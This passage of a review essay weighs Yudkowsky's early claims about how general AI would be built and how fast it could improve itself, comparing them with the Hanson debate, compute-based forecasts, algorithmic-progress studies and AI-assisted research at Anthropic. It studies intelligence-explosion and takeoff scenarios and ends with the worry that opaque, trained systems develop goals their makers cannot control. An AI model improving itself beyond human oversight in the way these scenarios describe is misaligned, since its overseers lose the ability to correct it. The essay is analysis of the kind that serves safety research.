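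Near the end, Yudkowsky published a list of his positions, explicitly leaving out the justifications. He wrote that intelligence is "mostly about architecture", and that architecture is "mostly about deep insights". His model example of a deep insight was the Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects from which a program can calculate probabilities. He also believed that a well-designed mind would need so little data that a few programmer-teachers could supply it at first, with a large store of electronic data available later. This is his plainest statement of the insight claim, and it includes part of the small-project claim. But a successful idea like the Bayesian network shows only that deep insights exist, not how many a complete mind requires or how much ordinary work has to go with them.

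Hanson put more weight on content, the knowledge and useful parts a mind has accumulated. He endorsed Lenat's lesson from Eurisko, that "architecture is overrated" and AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. On this view, Cyc's enormous store of facts was worth having, and future systems with better designs could import it. Hanson also saw human abilities as the product of many modular innovations built up through competition, with an occasional change of architecture.

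Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He wrote that a trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, and a chimpanzee's mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that computers already do many things no chimpanzee can, so researchers should develop whichever weak abilities look most likely to lead to stronger ones. Yudkowsky's example is a good argument that storing sentences is not the same as understanding them, but it is a weak argument against content in general, because even a mind that learns well still has a great deal to learn.

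Computing power remained part of Yudkowsky's case. One of his slogans was that humans have only four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, so people should imagine an AI that suddenly acquires a thousand times as much power. He told Hanson that an AI could both enlarge its brain and redesign its software, which would have much larger effects than running faster or making copies. Hanson replied that economists already model products whose parts get better and cheaper. They were debating how easily anyone can improve the parts of a mind and how much the improvements help.

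Yudkowsky's argument for speed was less convincing. A processor running at 2 billion steps a second performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century. He considered this a narrow range, so he argued that an AI that took off at all would probably take less than a week or more than a century. He called this a "pretty naive version" of the argument, and two days later he conceded that a two-year takeoff would support his case just as well. If uncertainty were spread evenly over fifteen powers of ten, the four between a week and a century would still hold more than a quarter of the probability. An AI may also have to wait for experiments or new chips, and its processor speed doesn't determine how long those take.

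Hanson's closing objection was the most damaging to the insight claim. He accepted that evolution is a poor designer and has probably left large improvements to find. But he argued that this doesn't show how much architecture matters compared with content, or how quickly people could find a better architecture. He wrote that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Yudkowsky estimated that removing the obvious waste from scientific thinking, such as chasing red herrings, would speed it up at least a thousandfold. That is an estimate of how much a better design would help, and it gives little indication of how hard one is to find.

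### Returns on better minds

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to make the disagreement more precise. He asked what return an AI gets when it invests its thinking in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and then uses the stronger mind to invest again. This framework treats both hardware and design as sources of improvement.

He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons that result from each neutron in the reactor. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's reactor, *k* reached 1.0006 and the output doubled every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k* if a small share of the neutrons had not appeared after a delay. Yudkowsky offered this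 as a simple case in which a small change in returns makes a huge difference to growth, and insisted that it was not evidence about AI.

He then described three possibilities for AI:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Progress gets exponentially harder, so an investment of *w* returns only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, the natural logarithm gives a return of about 6.908, and reinvesting that raises it only to about 6.915.
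- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI gradually speeds up the world economy, but no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed the description.
- **Explosion (*k* well above 1).** One AI reinvests its gains so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

His main evidence for the third was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so substantial gains in intelligence had apparently not become exponentially harder. He also argued that people had invented farming, science and computers without being able to use the gains to make their brains larger or faster, as an AI could.

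Yudkowsky admitted that this summary of evolution was "incredibly oversimplified". He had also written in LOGI that early gains in language and intelligence tended to increase the selection pressure for more. If that pressure was rising, similar lengths of time don't mean similar difficulty. Brains were also growing, so the evolutionary record doesn't separate returns to better design from returns to size. The argument makes a general fizzle less likely, at least up to the human level, but it can't be used to measure *k* for a machine. Yudkowsky presented the whole subject as an open problem.

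### Forecasts based on computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when AI would transform the world. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network comparable to a human brain, then asked when somebody could afford it. According to the essay *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

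Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked this kind of forecast through an imagined conversation with several generations of forecasters. The first is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and expected strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers would match it. Yudkowsky replied that the date depends on three things: the computing power available, what people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters had a graph only of the available computing power. As knowledge grows, the computing power needed falls, and AI arrives when the amount available reaches the amount needed.

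Yudkowsky later made the insight claim more carefully. He argued that knowledge and computing power can substitute for each other, which no longer required a small team or a few brilliant ideas. He still held that someone who really understood minds could build one with less computation than the brain uses, because neurons are slow and noisy and evolution had little time to refine general intelligence. At the extreme, he imagined a textbook from the future that explained how to build AI on a home computer from 1995.

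Yudkowsky pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts to show how little its specifications help in predicting when AI will arrive. Nobody would predict AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, so he saw no reason to base a prediction on the brain's computation either. The comparison is effective against treating the brain as a blueprint, but it goes too far, because a neural network often improves with more computation, while a program gains nothing from wasting more electricity.

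Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that forecasters always place strong AI about thirty years away. Cotra's median fits the rule well, though Moravec's 22 years does not. Yudkowsky included his own record among the failures, since in 1999 he had named 2020 as the most realistic date for a seed AI to surpass humanity.

Yudkowsky's imagined opponents from Open Philanthropy make two good replies. The first is that their model already includes better algorithms, which halve the computation required every two or three years. Yudkowsky answers that new methods don't behave like a steady discount. If they did, researchers using the methods of 2006 could have reproduced any AI result of 2021 with fifty times as much computing power, which he finds absurd. The opponents also ask whether their figure at least gives a rough upper limit. He replies that it would only if existing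 network designs worked at the necessary size, which he doubts. But he concedes that their complaint is partly fair when they say he can't call the estimate both uninformative and predictably too late. He therefore separates his criticism that the method reveals very little from his own view, which implies an earlier date.

The review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) found that Cotra had predicted the growth in spending and hardware fairly well but badly underestimated progress in algorithms. Cotra had expected better algorithms to make computation about 30% more effective each year, while later data from the research group Epoch put the gain at about 200%. Faster algorithmic progress, together with more hardware and longer training runs, made effective computing power grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. With the newer figures, an updated version of the model gives a date of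 2030. The new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected had not appeared, but he was right that knowledge would bring the date forward. The growth in knowledge also proved much easier to measure and plot than he had thought.

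## How the claims fared against deep learning

The language models that lead AI in 2026 are much simpler in design than the mind Yudkowsky described in LOGI. Most are Transformers, a type of network Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation. A Transformer repeats the same basic block many times (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3), and in each block every word can draw information directly from the words before it. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to teach it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

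### Parts that nobody designed

Yudkowsky expected programmers to write the sensory modalities, and to lead an AI through small graded tasks before it could grasp a concept like "five". Deep learning needed neither, since networks trained on photographs developed detectors for edges in their early layers and for whole objects in later ones, and language models learned grammar, arithmetic and programming from text. This is strong evidence against the complexity claim if that claim is about what people have to design.

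Deep learning's success is weaker evidence about what a finished mind contains. In 2024 Anthropic researchers broke down the internal activity of the model Claude 3 Sonnet into as many as 34 million features, patterns that each correspond to some topic, object or kind of behavior. A simple design had acquired a great deal of structure through training. But features are more like concepts than subsystems, so this doesn't show that the network consists of the interdependent parts Yudkowsky had in mind.

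One of those features responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to photographs of it. When the researchers forced the feature far above its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The same feature could therefore both detect a concept and impose it, which is the first thing Yudkowsky required of a concept kernel. The resemblance is loose, partly because the researchers' method uses one set of numbers to read a feature and another to write it, so the feature is not strictly a single internal direction. The model also did not fit the concept to its context when it called itself a bridge. That is closer to the failure Yudkowsky had warned about, painting a flat red patch in the outline of a lemon. The finding does not confirm a prediction of his, because he proposed no way of learning kernels that resembles next-word prediction.

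Several of his other judgments hold up well. He was right that a mind should learn its knowledge instead of having people type it in, and that perception works through layers of features. Semantic networks, which he rejected, are not central to the leading models. He also expected AI to become good at programming early. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the evaluation group METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. But such models learned to program from ordinary code and feedback on their attempts, without the special modality for code that LOGI proposed.

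LOGI also cites evidence that supports a more general learner than Yudkowsky wanted. Work on brain damage suggested that the brain area for recognizing faces also helps people acquire very fine expertise in other visual subjects. Yudkowsky concluded that designers should be careful about leaving out parts that look unnecessary. The same evidence fits a general-purpose visual learner that practice has specialized for faces.

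### How much better methods contributed

The insight claim is harder to test, because developers improved their methods and bought more computing power at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the score rises along an S-shaped curve as the model gets better. They then related a model's capability *C* to the computation *F* used in training it:

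*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with more computation, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Models in the same family share methods and data, so *k* was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, and it averaged 0.168. Among leading models *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

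This is a large gain, but the estimate is very uncertain. The Llama 3.1 family alone gives a factor of about 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. The result also depends on which models are included. A commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argued that its high figure came mainly from a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods.

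Developers' data also point to better methods as a source of progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves open whether the largest models used more. Kaplan still considered computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

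Some of the gain came after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's post for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The models had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a network much more capable even if it predicts text no better than before. But reinforcement learning also uses computation, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from more computation.

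The equation from Ho and colleagues assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small networks and removing recent improvements. Most individual changes, such as a better optimizer, reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. An earlier study had estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of about 22,000, so these experiments accounted for only a small part of it.

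They found much of the missing gain in the move to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time while carrying a memory forward. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated a factor of 352. A better balance between network size and data added a factor of 3.7, and together the two changes made up 88% of the gain they could account for, on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is very long, because their largest Transformer had only 29 million adjustable weights, and small errors in the measured trends would change the result considerably.

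If the finding holds, it supports part of Yudkowsky's 2021 argument against Cotra's forecast. He objected to treating better methods as a steady reduction in the computation needed, and the finding is that an old method falls further behind as computation increases. Much of the progress also came from one change of architecture, which fits the insight claim better than a long series of tweaks would. But the Transformer's advantage was fairly small on modest hardware, so a researcher with a small computer would have gained much less from it and might not have noticed how important it was.

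Gundlach and colleagues also showed that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline model. They considered Transformers with a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as developers train them on larger budgets. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, it stays constant at a factor of two. The design stays the same while the budget grows. The training budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, so some apparent progress in ideas may be a result of spending.

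Computing power may also help to produce the ideas. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which investment in computing power leads to better algorithms. They noted that computing power and the length of tasks AI can complete both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and derived that growth in one must be proportional to growth in the other. The link from computing power to algorithms is an assumption of the model, so it can't settle the dispute, but their separate effects are hard to determine from the historical record because both grew steadily.

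### Better algorithms without a theory of mind

In all these estimates, algorithmic progress means anything that lets developers reach the same performance with less computation. It need not involve insight into how minds work.

For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public model-building recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The data improved because researchers collected far more of the web and filtered it better, for instance by training a program to predict which pages would help a model. This takes skill and a lot of testing, but it is very different from the deep insights Yudkowsky described in 2008.

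Patel and Han warned against concluding that work on models mattered little. Much of it made larger runs possible by keeping training stable and fast enough. Careful data filtering may matter less for large networks, which can tolerate poor data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly points out that keeping faster chips busy takes a lot of engineering work, yet an outside observer sees only that the company has trained a bigger model. Some ingenuity therefore counts as growth in computing power. This work gives the insight claim some support, but only if "insight" includes learning how to run very large computers efficiently.

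Even the Transformer came out of an effort to translate text well and train networks quickly, without a general theory of thought. This record is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's 2008 position that intelligence is mostly a matter of deep insights. It fits much better with his later position that knowledge and computing power can substitute for each other.

### The price of a leading model

The small-project claim has done worst of the four so far. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A computer performing a billion operations a second, roughly a personal computer of 2002, would need about three billion years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

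LOGI's estimate of the brain's computing power, 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, makes the comparison less extreme. At that rate, a brain would take about 160 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, which is eight times as many as it performs by the age of twenty. Yudkowsky's estimate was an upper limit, so the true ratio may be higher. These figures don't rule out that somebody who understood minds perfectly could manage with much less computation, but they do show that the understanding people have reached so far is not enough for a small team with modest hardware.

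Small teams can still find important methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much computation researchers had used to develop the methods in two leading open models. FlashAttention, which makes Transformers faster by moving less data in and out of memory, took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 160,000 times fewer than 10²⁶. Barnett estimated that researchers could have developed about half of the methods with no more than eight modern AI chips. But good methods don't remove the need for a large, expensive training run.

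### AI at work on AI

LOGI placed self-improvement after a long period in which an AI helps its programmers. Something like that period has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

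Much of AI research is engineering and testing, and models have become very good at parts of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which AI systems reproduce published results. Their success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is much easier than thinking of it. Claude's 26% share would fit the third of LOGI's four stages if people still supply most of the creativity.

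It is less clear whether AI is already speeding up progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators, who had unusual access to the company, found that its research had sped up and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

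Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that the 80% figure understates the contribution of the computers that run experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so doubling labor alone speeds up progress by only about 46%. When he accounted for the growth in computing power, AI's share of the acceleration fell to less than half.

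In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a simpler explanation than AI speeding up its own development. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic was getting the same benefit later. Agents in 2024 were too weak to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so this is a serious alternative.

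OpenAI's pretraining data show a more dramatic change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the company's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. That might be an early sign of the feedback Yudkowsky described. But Radar Digital reported that measures of the finished models' abilities have not accelerated to match, and researchers disagree about why.

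A fast takeoff also requires the returns to research to remain high. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, measured these returns by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. A ratio above 1 implies explosive improvement even on fixed hardware, so it plays much the same role as *k* in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. Methods that work best at large scale can make the ratio look too high, because an AI improving itself on fixed hardware would not get the larger scale.

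Davidson illustrated the problem with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it. The new methods seem to reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 3.3. But at the company's 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations, the old methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the new ones, a factor of only 2.5. He expected the error to be small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. The self-improvement claim therefore remains possible, but the real ratio is unknown outside the companies.

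### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to their old debate in October 2017, after Google DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Within three days it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and it used one network where earlier versions had used two. Yudkowsky thought this favored his side, because a simple design had very quickly overtaken programs that learned from human games. He also admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

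Hanson replied that people already had many simple, general tools that outperform humans at particular tasks, such as linear regression, which fits a line to data. He argued that winning at Go did not show how many tools a general mind would need. The objection was fair, but AlphaGo Zero still weakened his case for accumulated content. It also weakened LOGI's complexity claim, since it won with a single network and a search procedure. Language models then shifted the evidence back toward Hanson on content, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

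In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel criticized Yudkowsky's record of predictions, citing LOGI as one example. He argued that nobody had built anything significant on it, and saw no sign that it had started a promising but slower route to general AI. He thought Hanson had been closer to the truth in treating computing power and data as central, though he didn't defend Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc or for large numbers of modules. In his view, Yudkowsky's arguments had never justified much confidence that a few programmers could find some deep insights and build a world-changing AI with mid-2000s computers.

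The independent writer Gwern Branwen, who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, disagreed, replying that Yudkowsky had never ruled out deep learning. Branwen said Yudkowsky thought such methods would be extremely dangerous if they worked, and favored more formal designs because people might be able to prove them safe. Branwen also thought deep learning looked much more like Yudkowsky's picture than Hanson's, because simple, general programs had taken over whole fields that once relied on separate expert-built systems, and small differences in code could produce large differences in ability.

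Branwen's second point is a strong reply to Hanson, but it doesn't defend LOGI. If a short, generic program can acquire broad abilities through training, the complexity claim is wrong about what people have to design. Branwen's first point is only partly right. Yudkowsky did allow generic methods a supporting role, but he denied in LOGI that one could be a complete mind by itself, for reasons unrelated to safety. Garfinkel conceded that Branwen had read more of the early writing, but that doesn't weaken Garfinkel's criticism of the small-project claim.

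Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that scaling went further than he expected. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that GPT-4 was somewhat smarter than he had thought the technology would become. He added that he didn't know how much of this came from size alone, because OpenAI had not published the design. That qualification is reasonable, given how much methods and data have contributed since.

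In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, but not how the resulting weights produce its behavior. By this account, companies have built highly capable systems without the understanding of minds that Yudkowsky once expected them to need. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming because people who don't understand how a system works have little control over the goals it develops.
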